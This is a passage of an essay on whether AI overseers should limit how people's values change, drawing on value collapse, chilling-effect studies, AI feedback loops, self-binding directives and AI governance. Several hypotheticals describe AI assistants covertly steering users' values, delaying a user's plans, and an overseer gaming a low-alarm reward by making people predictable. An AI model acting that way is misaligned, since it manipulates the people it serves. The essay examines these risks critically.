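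The overseer can't observe what Marta would have come to value without the assistant, or whether her approval is independent of what the assistant did to her. It could try to find out by showing her, at thirty-six, that for years the assistant had mentioned the failures of pacifism more often than its successes, and asking whether she still stands by her views.

This works better for beliefs than for values. If Grace believed that the jazz club was free and learns that it isn't, she can drop the belief. But if she learns how the chatbot got her interested in jazz, she will still hear what she has learned to hear in the music, and her enjoyment no longer depends on anything the chatbot told her. She may resent the company and still love jazz. An overseer that wanted her to have a real choice would have to tell her about the steering in the first few weeks, when it has the least evidence that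 any steering is happening.

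## Can oversight itself distort people's values?

An overseer that looks for other people's influence on Marta also influences her itself. It has to describe her values, watch what she does, learn what is normal for people like her and sometimes hold her back. Any of these could change what she cares about, even if the designers only wanted to protect her.

### When a measure replaces a value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for a process in which simple, explicit measures crowd out richer values. Nora Ammann extends his account to AI. The process runs roughly as follows:

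1. People's values guide their attention. Someone who values her health notices what she eats.
2. An explicit measure draws a sharp line around what counts, and so also around what doesn't.
3. People pay less attention to whatever the measure leaves out, including things they would care about if they thought about them.
4. Because they no longer notice these things, they don't find out that the measure is missing them, and they don't correct it.

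The fourth step causes the lasting damage. All measures are imperfect, and people normally improve them by noticing when they produce silly results. Ammann calls this ability to notice and absorb mistakes "error metabolism", a term she takes from William Wimsatt.

Suppose a student goes to university because she is curious about history. Every term she gets an average grade that measures her progress. She chooses courses in which she expects high marks, avoids a difficult seminar on medieval law and stops reading books that won't come up in the exam. After three years she still says she cares about history, but in practice she cares about the grade. Nobody argued her out of her curiosity, and she has had few experiences that might have revived it.

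Grades are useful because they leave out most of what students learned, and an employer couldn't compare a historian with a chemist otherwise. Ammann accepts this, and she claims only that explicit measures tend to narrow people's attention, not that they always do.

AI could make the problem worse by applying a measure more strictly and in more areas of life. Ammann's example is an AI that screens job applications. Suppose a firm scores 1,000 applicants by grades and experience, and fifty of the low scorers are unusually inventive and would be its best employees. A human reader who applies the criteria loosely might let through one low scorer in twenty-five. Two of the fifty would then get an interview, and the firm might realise that it values inventiveness. An AI that applies the criteria exactly would let none of the fifty through. The firm would then meet only high scorers, see some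 of them do well, and conclude that its criteria work.

An overseer that gives Marta's nonviolence a weight of 0.90 has created a measure of this kind. If she can see the number, she may start protecting it and think less about things that are harder to score, such as whether she is being fair to people who disagree with her. Hiding the number prevents this, but the overseer will still protect only the values on its list, and its influence on her will be hidden, which is how some philosophers define manipulation.

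The evidence for value collapse is mainly familiar examples such as citation counts, step counts and social media likes. These show that the process is plausible but not how common or strong it is. Plenty of students and teachers complain that grades miss what matters, so some people clearly still notice what a measure leaves out. An overseer could encourage this by regularly asking Marta open questions about what she cares about, without using the list.

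### Avoiding what an overseer might flag

People may also change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences of surveillance or regulation. In June 2013, the press began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then read less about subjects that might look suspicious.

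Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Readers viewed them about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them.

Average monthly views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. In each of two months, fighting between Israel and Hamas sent about a million readers to the article on Hamas, which distorted the trend lines. Excluding that article, views dropped immediately by just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month.

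Penney then compared the thirty articles that an online survey had rated most sensitive with other groups of articles:

| Articles | Immediate change in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, most sensitive | −26% |
| Domestic security agencies | −19%, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure | −2%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

Since Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views in the same month, surveillance can explain only about ten percentage points of the drop. The comparison with security agencies is also less clear than it looks, because a statistically significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another don't show that the two differ. The gap becomes much larger, 25% against 7%, when Penney corrects for the fact that each month's views tend to resemble the previous month's. An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine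 Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the careful analysis but points out that Penney counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This gradual move can't easily explain a sudden drop, but it could explain part of the later decline. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole, which kept rising, covered all platforms.

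A more serious challenge came in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent organisation brought against the NSA. Penney (2018) restated his finding to the court in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*. Salzberg (2019), the government's statistical expert, replied in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that views of the 48 articles had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. He suggested that the Boston Marathon bombings may have caused the April peak. He also argued that Penney's method assumes a single change in June and would therefore attribute an earlier decline to the disclosures. His analysis of data up to 2018 found no long-term fall.

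Salzberg was working for the defendant, but the timing is a real problem for Penney's conclusion. A modest, temporary chilling effect is plausible, but the evidence for a lasting one is weak.

Reading less about a subject can affect which values people come to hold, even though it is not itself a change in values. One explanation Penney offers for the Hamas article's two peaks is that people wanted news badly enough to ignore any worry about surveillance. If so, surveillance mainly deters idle curiosity, which is how many new values start. Someone working towards a value she can't yet explain would be especially easy to deter.

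Penney doubts that readers feared prosecution, since looking things up on Wikipedia is legal. They may have worried about seeming deviant. An overseer that never reported anyone to the authorities could have the same effect. Suppose Marta's assistant compares her answers with last year's and starts a long conversation whenever they differ. She may learn to give her usual answer and keep her doubts about pacifism to herself. The assistant would then record steadier values, and its designers might take this as a sign of success.

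### Learning from people whom the system has influenced

An AI system that learns from people and also advises them can end up learning from its own influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies this loop with a formal model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the model, one AI adviser and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person repeatedly takes her own imperfect measurements and tells the AI her overall view. The AI combines everyone's views and reports the result, which each person then combines with her own evidence. Everyone mistakenly treats the AI's report as independent information, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report their increased confidence to the AI, and count that evidence again when the AI reports back.

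Let $N$ be the number of participants including the AI, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives to each person's view, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group fails to reach the true answer if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which a unit of the AI's confidence is multiplied when it goes out to everyone and comes back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, this factor is $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$, so one unit becomes 1,024 after five round trips. New measurements add only a constant amount at each step, so the group becomes certain of whatever its early measurements happened to suggest. If both weights are 0.05, the factor is 0.25, and the unit shrinks toward zero with repeated trips.

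With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues consider a fairly weak condition. But if the AI averages people's views, giving each person a weight of 0.01, the echo grows only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. The model also leaves out forces that could correct the group, such as fact-checking, and it assumes a question with a true answer, which questions about values may not have.

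In the simulation, small language models played 100 people with different views on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted another language model, which they took to be an expert authority but which only summarised their own views. On all four topics, opinions bunched together near one end of the scale. This shows that this feedback loop can produce conformity among language models instructed to trust an authority. People may be more stubborn, and they would also encounter new evidence.

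For real conversations, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year. They discarded about 98,000 that looked automated. They mainly measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. If the loop exists, this variety should start to fall faster when a version trained on more recent human data replaces the old model.

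On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could test. But for one of the three, most of the other measures showed no significant change. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of new versions on variety was negative on all six measures, but it was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure.

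Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. The data also record what people wrote about, which can change even if their values stay the same. For example, someone may stop discussing religion with ChatGPT because the new version is better at helping with her tax return.

The loop is especially dangerous when an overseer judges Marta's changes by comparing her with similar people. If those people also have overseers, the comparison partly measures the overseers' earlier influence. Suppose the overseers move everyone a tenth of the way towards the group's average each year. A person one unit from the average moves 0.1 units in the first year, which most bounds would allow, and the average doesn't change. But after ten years, the differences between people have shrunk to about 35% of their original size.

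Giving everyone a personal overseer wouldn't remove the problem. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In the formal model, one person and one AI cross the threshold when $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, which takes much more trust than it would in a large group. Marta might come to trust her assistant that much. If it keeps telling her that she has always cared about nonviolence, and she takes this as evidence of who she really is, her next answer will confirm its record.

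### Giving up on what the bound rules out

People may stop wanting what a limit set by oversight puts out of reach, as a girl may stop wanting to go to school because her village has no school. The philosopher Jon Elster compares such adaptive preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox changes without noticing, because wanting the grapes has become uncomfortable. Elster contrasts this with deliberately learning to want what one can have.

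Suppose whenever Marta looks into joining the army reserve, her assistant suggests waiting another six months. After the third delay, she may decide that the army never really interested her. The overseer would see that she is content within her limits and could wrongly conclude that they fit her values.

Oversight risks distorting people's values mainly when it limits which values they can adopt, because they may stop wanting what it forbids. A rule against secretly selecting facts to influence Marta doesn't carry this risk, since it leaves every value open to her. A limit on how fast values can change carries an intermediate risk, because a long enough delay can feel like a refusal.

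Rewarding an overseer for keeping alarms low could make things worse. Even someone with steady values sets off false alarms if her answers vary from week to week, so the overseer would gain by making her more predictable. Since people waver more on difficult questions, it could do this by steering her away from them.

Carroll and colleagues' unpenalised recommender did much the same to its simulated users. Ammann imagines an AI assistant that helps a man called George choose a new hobby. If its designers reward it for making him predictable, or for serving a fixed list of his values, he is less likely to discover something he would never have thought of.

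Farquhar and colleagues' method ignores any reward that a system gains by changing the person. It is hard to apply here because an overseer that designers judge by how steady Marta's values are can earn reward only through her values, whereas a recommender has other ways to earn it. It would be safer to judge the overseer by how much improper influence it catches, and to give it no credit just because her values didn't change that year.

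### Why a mistaken bound could last

Human institutions also make people conform, but they eventually change or collapse, usually because leaders die and their successors disagree with them, soldiers refuse to defend the government, or foreign powers invade. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove many of these causes. An institution run by AI systems would not need human successors or soldiers, and if it had no serious rivals, nobody could invade it.

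The system could also preserve its instructions almost perfectly. If each human generation had a 99% chance of passing on a rule unchanged, the rule would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations intact. A computer can store several copies of a rule and use the version that most of them share. If each of eleven copies independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most were wrong would be less than one in two billion, and the system could repair any damaged copies before the next check.

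Perfect storage would not prevent all drift, because an AI that learns about the world might come to interpret its instructions differently. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests several precautions. The institution could restart an AI in its original state to judge a new situation, give several copies the evidence in different orders, or have less experienced systems check the more experienced ones. If an argument kept causing trouble, the institution could stop its systems from encountering it. In an extreme case, it could halt all philosophical inquiry, both among its own systems and in the rest of the world.

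These precautions would make the overseer reliable, but they could also entrench the kind of mistake that value collapse makes hard to notice. Digital error correction keeps a stored instruction the same, while Ammann's error metabolism helps people discover that the instruction was wrong. Suppose a bound protects Marta's generation from one form of propaganda but also stops people from caring about some new kind of being. Eleven perfect copies would preserve both the protection and the mistake. People who grew up under the bound might not miss what it ruled out, so few would ask for a change.

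*AGI and Lock-in* claims that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. The argument assumes that people can make AI reliably pursue the goals they choose, which nobody yet knows how to do for advanced systems. For the longest periods of stability, it also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers support the institution. Marta's assistant is far from being such an institution. But an institution could become more stable gradually, first planning for a few decades and later for centuries, so there might be no single moment when people realised that a bound had become permanent.

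A long-lasting rule isn't always bad. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people might want to protect basic human rights for a very long time, or to build an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, can change. A limit of that kind would be much less dangerous, as long as the overseer didn't also influence the voting and reflection.

### Nobody's values develop in neutral conditions

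Defenders of oversight can fairly reply that outside influences shape people's values even without an overseer. Universities used grades long before anyone proposed an overseer, and the WildChat users were talking to an ordinary chatbot. Employers reward some values and punish others, and friends may drop someone who changes her mind. New technology also affects values without anyone intending it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread.

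How much recommender systems contribute is less clear. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments, observational studies and simulations in which recommenders confined people to views they already agreed with. They also cite studies with opposing findings, and reviews of the evidence have been inconclusive.

The reply is right that oversight should be compared with what would happen without it. If an overseer makes people 5% more alike, but advertising and social media would otherwise have made them 20% more alike, then on this measure the overseer has protected them. It would be unreasonable to reject oversight merely because it has some influence.

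But it doesn't follow from this reply that one more influence is harmless. Marta's employer, her husband and her old friends push her in different directions, and she can use what she learns from one to resist another. An overseer that watched all of these influences and could block any of them would have a different kind of power, especially if most people used the same overseer. Defenders could answer that a few large platforms already have nearly this much power, but that would be a reason to limit the platforms too.

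### Telling distortion from protection

If people's values became less varied, that would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove that an overseer was distorting them. An overseer that kept ten people in every hundred from joining a cult would reduce variety, and nobody would have good reason to object. Finding that people change less under oversight wouldn't help either, because both a good overseer and an oppressive one would have that effect.

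The most informative test would compare how people respond to manipulation and to honest argument. Researchers could randomly assign people to have an overseer or not, then expose some of them to a manipulative campaign and others to an open debate, with their consent to a study of influence. Invented results might look like this:

| Group | Changed after manipulation | Changed after honest argument |
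|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 30% | 30% |
| Overseer A | 10% | 30% |
| Overseer B | 10% | 10% |

Suppose one overseer protects people from manipulation but lets honest arguments change their minds, while another prevents both from changing their minds. A researcher who tested only for manipulation would rate the two equally. Testing whether honest arguments can still change people's minds requires agreeing beforehand on which arguments are honest, so researchers should start with clear cases, such as a debate in which both sides can check and answer each other's claims.

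A third group could have an overseer that visibly monitors them but never intervenes. If these people read less widely than people without an overseer, or avoid subjects they expect it to flag, being watched is enough to change them. Interviewers who don't know which values the overseer tracks could look for value collapse by asking everyone what matters in their lives. If people with the overseer talked more about the tracked values than the comparison group did, and less about everything else, the overseer would be narrowing their values.

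Researchers could also switch the overseer off for some people after a few years. If Marta had kept her pacifism for her own reasons, it should mostly survive honest debate without the overseer's help. If many people quickly took up interests that the bound had ruled out, they had probably been adapting to it, like the fox. This test would miss people who had adapted so fully that the old wish never returned. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could run randomised experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, and a similar tool could add or remove an overseer. Researchers would need to start before most people had an overseer, while they could still find a comparison group.

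## Who could give an overseer the authority to limit value change?

Even an overseer that protected people from manipulation without distorting their values would need permission to do so. Marta could give it herself, but she would probably give it for opposite purposes at twenty-six and at thirty-six. An overseer might also appeal to the person she would be after ideal reflection, or to her country's government.

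### Binding one's older self

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he has become cynical, and he asks her to revoke the document.

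Most people think that anyone of sound mind can waive a promise made to him. The middle-aged man can therefore release the wife from her promise if he is the person she made it to. Parfit suggests that she might reasonably deny that he is. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's identity over time consists mainly of psychological links such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be strong or weak. When few of these links remain, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. On this view, the wife made her promise to the young man, who no longer exists to release her, so she is bound as she would be by a promise to someone who has died.

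Marta could have given her assistant the same kind of instruction at twenty-six. But *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) shows that Parfit's reasoning also works against the young man. Parfit holds that a promise binds only the self that made it. If the young man and the husband are different selves, the young man is giving away somebody else's land. If they are the same self, the husband can release his wife from her promise. She has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her earlier self's promise may not bind her. And if her husband's loss of his ideals counts as a death, she is his widow, while the document requires a wife's consent.

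An assistant that stored Marta's instruction word for word would avoid the problem of the wife's own change. But the objection about property applies more strongly to such an assistant, because the older Marta's conscience belongs to her even more clearly than the estate belongs to the older Russian. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes such commitments more plausible, and accepts that it strictly implies nothing about them.

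The wife also has much less power than an overseer of value change would. She can stop her husband from keeping the land, but he is still free to think what he likes about socialism. If an overseer kept his ideals in place, nobody would resent the promise, but only because the cynical husband who might have objected to it would never exist.

### A vote for the past, or a veto?

Richard Pettigrew proposes a less drastic way to take earlier selves seriously, which is to weigh the values of past, present and future selves together. He summarises the proposal in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate blog post named after his book. He treats a person as a group of selves with different values, where the present self decides for the group until the next one takes over. The present self has to give some weight to future selves because its decisions affect them, and it may owe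 something to past selves if their sacrifices put it where it is. Pettigrew doesn't fix the weights, and he lets the present self favour its own values a little.

Suppose that Marta is thirty-one and considering a job at the defence ministry. Her self at twenty-six would have scored the job at $-4$, and her present and future selves score it at $+3$ on average. If the past self gets a share $w$ of the total weight, the job is worth taking when

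$$-4w + 3(1-w) > 0,$$

which holds as long as $w$ is below about 43%. The younger Marta has a vote, but she would need an unusually heavy one to win alone. Her claim to gratitude is doubtful too. She turned down the job with the missile firm for the sake of peace, and the older Marta, who would have liked the money, gained nothing from it.

On Pettigrew's account, the young Marta also has no right to appoint an overseer, because the power to decide passes from each self to the next. An overseer that held Marta to her old values would let her younger self keep that power after its turn had ended.

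Binding looks more reasonable when a change is brief. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media, but knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that afterwards he will wish he had stayed for five. An app that logs him off serves the preference he has both before and after. Pettigrew observes that people readily side with the earlier preference in cases of temptation, but much less readily when the change lasts, as it does for new parents. If people always had to keep to the plan they first liked best, they could never act on new values, and Pettigrew doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have that much control.

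Even the app raises what Pettigrew calls the binding problem. Many philosophers think that removing an option someone would have chosen reduces their autonomy. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, the app may leave it intact, because the user chose the restriction himself. If it belongs to each self separately, the self who wanted to stay online has lost some. Pettigrew doesn't try to solve this problem.

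### Consenting in advance to treatment

Psychiatry already has a way for people to bind their later selves. In a self-binding directive, a person consents in advance to hospital admission and treatment that she expects to refuse during a future mental health crisis. The German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she can't revoke the directive during the kind of crisis she wrote it for. Some people call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) explains that someone who knows mania will almost certainly do her enormous damage may prefer that people she trusts enforce treatment, even if she finds it traumatic.

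Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, asked people with the condition what they thought. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The analysis covers 932 who reported a professional diagnosis. Of these, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 10% thought it was a bad one. The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave in their own words:

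| Reason mentioned | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts a person's thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| A person's thinking is still valid when she is ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Directives are hard to write, update or apply | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Directives harm rights, autonomy or self-respect | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter had already given staff permission to detain her if necessary, and wrote that it "gives back the power to me". An opponent wrote that she enjoyed being manic and that she got a lot done and moved her life forward while manic, but couldn't convince a psychiatrist of this. Several people worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document.

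The 77% figure is probably too high for people with bipolar disorder in general. Only 5.6% of the mailing list responded, including carers, and people who like planning ahead were more likely to respond. The question also began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. But among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had themselves been in compulsory detention, compared with 25% of opponents.

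*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes the Dutch law on such directives. The person must be at least sixteen and write the directive with the professional who treats her, and an independent doctor must confirm that she has mental capacity. The directive must state when compulsory treatment should begin, what it may include, how long it may last and when it must stop. Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, which largely defeats the purpose of early treatment.

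Other countries give the earlier self less power. In Germany, according to Scholten and colleagues, advance directives are binding, but nobody can use one to order her own compulsory treatment on terms she has set. In Switzerland, doctors may depart from a directive if they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes, as *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* reports. England and Wales had no specific provision when Scholten and colleagues wrote. A new Mental Health Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). Its provisions on *Help and information for patients* cover "advance choice documents", in which someone with capacity states her wishes about her possible future admission,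 detention or treatment. This gives her less power than the Dutch law does. NHS Providers expects the Act to take eight to ten years to phase in (*The Mental Health Act 2025*, 2026).

### Why illness is different from a change of mind

A severe bipolar episode typically ends, and the person regains the capacity she had lost. Many people who write a directive have been through earlier episodes and know what they are guarding against, whereas Marta at twenty-six has no experience of being thirty-six. Doctors can also check for impaired capacity without considering whether they agree with the patient's conclusions. Scholten and colleagues define mental capacity as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values and preferences. Marta at thirty-six would pass an equivalent test for decisions about work or war, because she can explain what she cares about and act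 on it, and the test doesn't require her to care about the same things as before.

Scholten and colleagues say that overriding the refusal of someone who has capacity would be impermissible, and most survey respondents seemed to assume the same. Parfit draws a similar line. He allows that a smoker who asks a friend never to give her cigarettes can't cancel the request by begging for one, because addiction clouds her judgement. The Russian's judgement is clear, so Parfit has to make the stranger claim that the Russian has become a different self.

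*Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* applies the same distinction to people who receive animal organs. Some writers have proposed that these patients give irrevocable consent to infection control. The article argues that a Ulysses contract is justified because the person expects a period of impaired decision-making, and these patients don't expect one.

This practice could give an overseer some authority, but not much. Marta might reasonably tell her assistant to hold for two weeks any resignation letter she writes after three nights without sleep. That instruction is limited to a temporary state she can describe in advance, while an instruction to keep her a pacifist has no such limit. Even the psychiatric version has serious opponents. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the notion of impaired capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment.

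### The consent of someone who doesn't exist

If neither the younger nor the older Marta has the final word, an overseer might appeal to an idealised Marta who is better informed and thinks more clearly than either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Pettigrew's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) explains that, under this test, a government may nudge someone if he would assent afterwards, given plenty of time, all the relevant information and no biases.

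This assent, like any approval given afterwards, depends on the new values. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child. The man comes to love the child, and even when he learns what the government did, he is glad of it.

Requiring idealised assent beforehand as well would prevent this, but Pettigrew and Krister Bykvist have found a case where the stricter test fails too. Suppose a man now scores parenthood at 10 and life without children at 9, and would keep those values if he stayed childless. If he became a parent, he would score parenthood at 3 and childlessness at 1. He prefers parenthood at both times, so he would approve of the nudge before and after, even though it takes him from a life he would score at 9 to one he would score at 3. The test fails because it depends only on which option he prefers, not on how much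 he would come to value either.

An overseer also can't ask the idealised Marta for permission. Even if her reflections would lead to a single answer, the overseer would have to predict it and treat its own prediction as her permission. A lawyer who was certain that a client would sign a power of attorney still couldn't sign it for her. Such predictions may be useful as advice, because Marta can hear it and reject it.

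### Freedom to become someone else

A government might authorise an overseer without asking each person. Nora Ammann gives several reasons to think that an overseer that blocked legitimate value change would wrong the people affected. She asks us to consider a society that systematically or arbitrarily keeps people from pursuits that might give them new values. Most of us would call it authoritarian, even if nobody were poor or in prison. Such a society takes away what the philosopher Charles Taylor calls self-determination, a person's power to shape her own life.

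Ammann then argues that several moral standpoints would lead people to endorse this freedom. In her summary, Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is to act towards others as we would want everyone to be treated. If Marta wants room to develop her own values, she has to want it for other people too. John Rawls asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. Someone who might turn out to be a budding violinist in a town that despised music would want rules that let her learn. John Stuart Mill argues that because people have often been wrong about morality and about what is good for them, they should act on their best present view but protect their ability to change it. Mill was defending free speech, and later commentators have extended the argument to people's plans for their lives.

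Mill's argument is the most useful against a confident overseer, because it applies even to people who don't want to change. The Kantian argument has less force against someone who is certain of his faith and would gladly have everyone's values frozen, including his own. The argument from Rawls supports some oversight as well as freedom. Someone who doesn't know who she will be might turn out to be Elsa, whom a cult drugged into loving jazz, and she would want protection from that.

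All three arguments protect legitimate value change, so they don't rule out an overseer that stops only manipulation. Such an overseer would still wrong people whenever it mistook honest persuasion for manipulation.

Ammann also appeals to Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which creates a problem even for an overseer that never makes mistakes. On Pettit's view, a person is unfree if someone has unchecked power over her, whether or not they use it, so a slave is unfree even if her master is kind. Suppose an overseer could block anything Marta reads, but in ten years it blocks nothing. She could still read each book only because the overseer allowed it. To be free in Pettit's sense, she would need an effective way to contest and control what it does.

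### When nobody can check the overseer's reasons

Political institutions already exercise power that most citizens can't follow in detail. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent AI could have authority on similar terms. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, imagines a system with a limited task under a constitution. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or abolish the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. He then tests it on six dimensions:

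| Dimension | Question | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that requires new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand explanations and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
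| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Structural failure that requires new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't, and stay there? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Does everything else keep working if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it occurs however engineers build the system. Better design might fix the other two failures, both familiar from existing institutions. Several AI systems could check one another, so that a single failure did less damage, and courts or independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate. Those limits would be under constant pressure. Legislatures might hand over one new area after another because the system had done well in the last, a crisis might excuse it for exceeding its powers, and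 the boundaries between areas are vague. An overseer created to protect people from cults might come to supervise churches and then political parties, with each extension approved by vote.

The failure of legitimacy concerns public reason, Rawls's requirement that those in power justify their use of it on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which engineers might one day expose, from incomprehensible reasoning. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent citizen can understand it because the two think in broadly the same way. If a system's advantage comes from thoughts that no human can have, publishing them won't make them understandable, and restricting the system to reasons that people understand would remove its advantage.

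Institutional reform can't easily restore non-domination either. When officials dominate people, the usual remedy is to replace the officials, narrow their powers or strengthen the courts. Here the domination comes from the difference in ability, which constitutional changes wouldn't remove. A parliament might have the legal power to overrule the system but be unable to tell when it should.

Ordinary institutions can survive one weak check because their other checks work independently. A central bank may explain itself badly, but a committee can still question its governor and a government can decline to reappoint him. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people's ability to judge what the system is doing, so all three fail if people lose that ability.

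One could object that Rost fixes the result in advance by requiring comprehensible reasons from something he defines as incomprehensible. He replies that the test isn't rigged, because the same six questions give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the test can be passed, but the negative result on public reason still follows almost directly from his definition. The analysis is more useful for separating the problems a constitution could fix from those it couldn't.

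Superior knowledge alone wouldn't give an overseer authority. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that someone who knows best therefore has a right to rule. Joseph Raz's account of authority leaves more room for an overseer, because it allows an authority to direct people if obeying it helps them follow the reasons they already have better than deciding alone would. They need to be able to judge its record, but not to understand its thinking. Rost suggests restricting any such system to areas where people can assess it by its results.

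Limiting value change is a very poor candidate for delegation to an independent body. Citizens can compare a central bank's inflation figures with its target. But they would have to judge whether an overseer had improved people's values by using values that it had helped to preserve or change, and they would use those same values when voting on whether to renew its mandate.

Marta's assistant is not superintelligent, so people may be able to supervise it much as they supervise a central bank. But Rost warns that the checks can start to fail together when a system's abilities grow faster than people's means of understanding it. The assistant also remembers ten years of Marta's conversations, while she knows little about how it works.

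### Would aligned AI have to police people's values?

Perhaps nobody would need to appoint an overseer, because AI that reliably followed human values might become one. Price and Vold, philosophers at Cambridge, observe that people often treat one another terribly. Powerful machines that behaved no better would be dangerous, so safety seems to require machines that are ethically better than we are. This creates a "getting started" problem, since we have to tell the machines what to aim for while we are confused and divided about it. It also creates a "destination" problem, since machines that kept to high standards might discourage lapses we now take for granted, such as favouring our own group, and we could lose some of our autonomy.

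Price and Vold accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was with the freedom to own slaves or send children to work in factories. They worry that machines might restrict our choices so skilfully that we wouldn't notice, and that we would live in "a well-curated moral zoo". A modest version of this restriction could arrive soon. If a hospital system used AI to allocate resources, patients might get fairer treatment and senior doctors would lose some of their discretion.

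In the hospital case, though, the limits apply to what doctors do, and doctors remain free to think the AI is wrong. An AI can refuse to help someone discriminate without trying to make that person less prejudiced. And if people value working out their own values, an AI aligned with human values has a reason to let them do so. So alignment doesn't require an AI to police what people care about. But the difference between limiting actions and limiting values shrinks if people need the same AI for nearly everything, because its refusals then work like laws, and people may stop wanting what they can never have.

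### Exit, appeal, expiry and several overseers

People who would accept some oversight usually propose conditions on it, such as a right to leave. This right answers Beck's objection and the binding problem, because the older Marta isn't bound by her younger self if she can dismiss the overseer. But a manipulator could tell her to dismiss it. Requiring a month's notice would stop her from doing so on the night of a recruitment meeting but still let her leave if she meant it. The right is also worth little if every good assistant comes with the same overseer.

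A right of appeal addresses public reason and non-domination. When an overseer blocks something, Marta should be able to demand its reasons and take them to people who can overrule it. An appeal that only made the overseer reconsider would give her little control, as one of Rost's examples from the European Union illustrates. National parliaments can object that a draft law goes beyond what the EU needs to do, and if enough of them object, the European Commission has to review the draft. In 2012, twelve parliaments passed the threshold for the first time. The Commission could have kept the draft despite their objections. It withdrew the draft, but said it did so because the draft lacked political support in the Council, where national governments vote.

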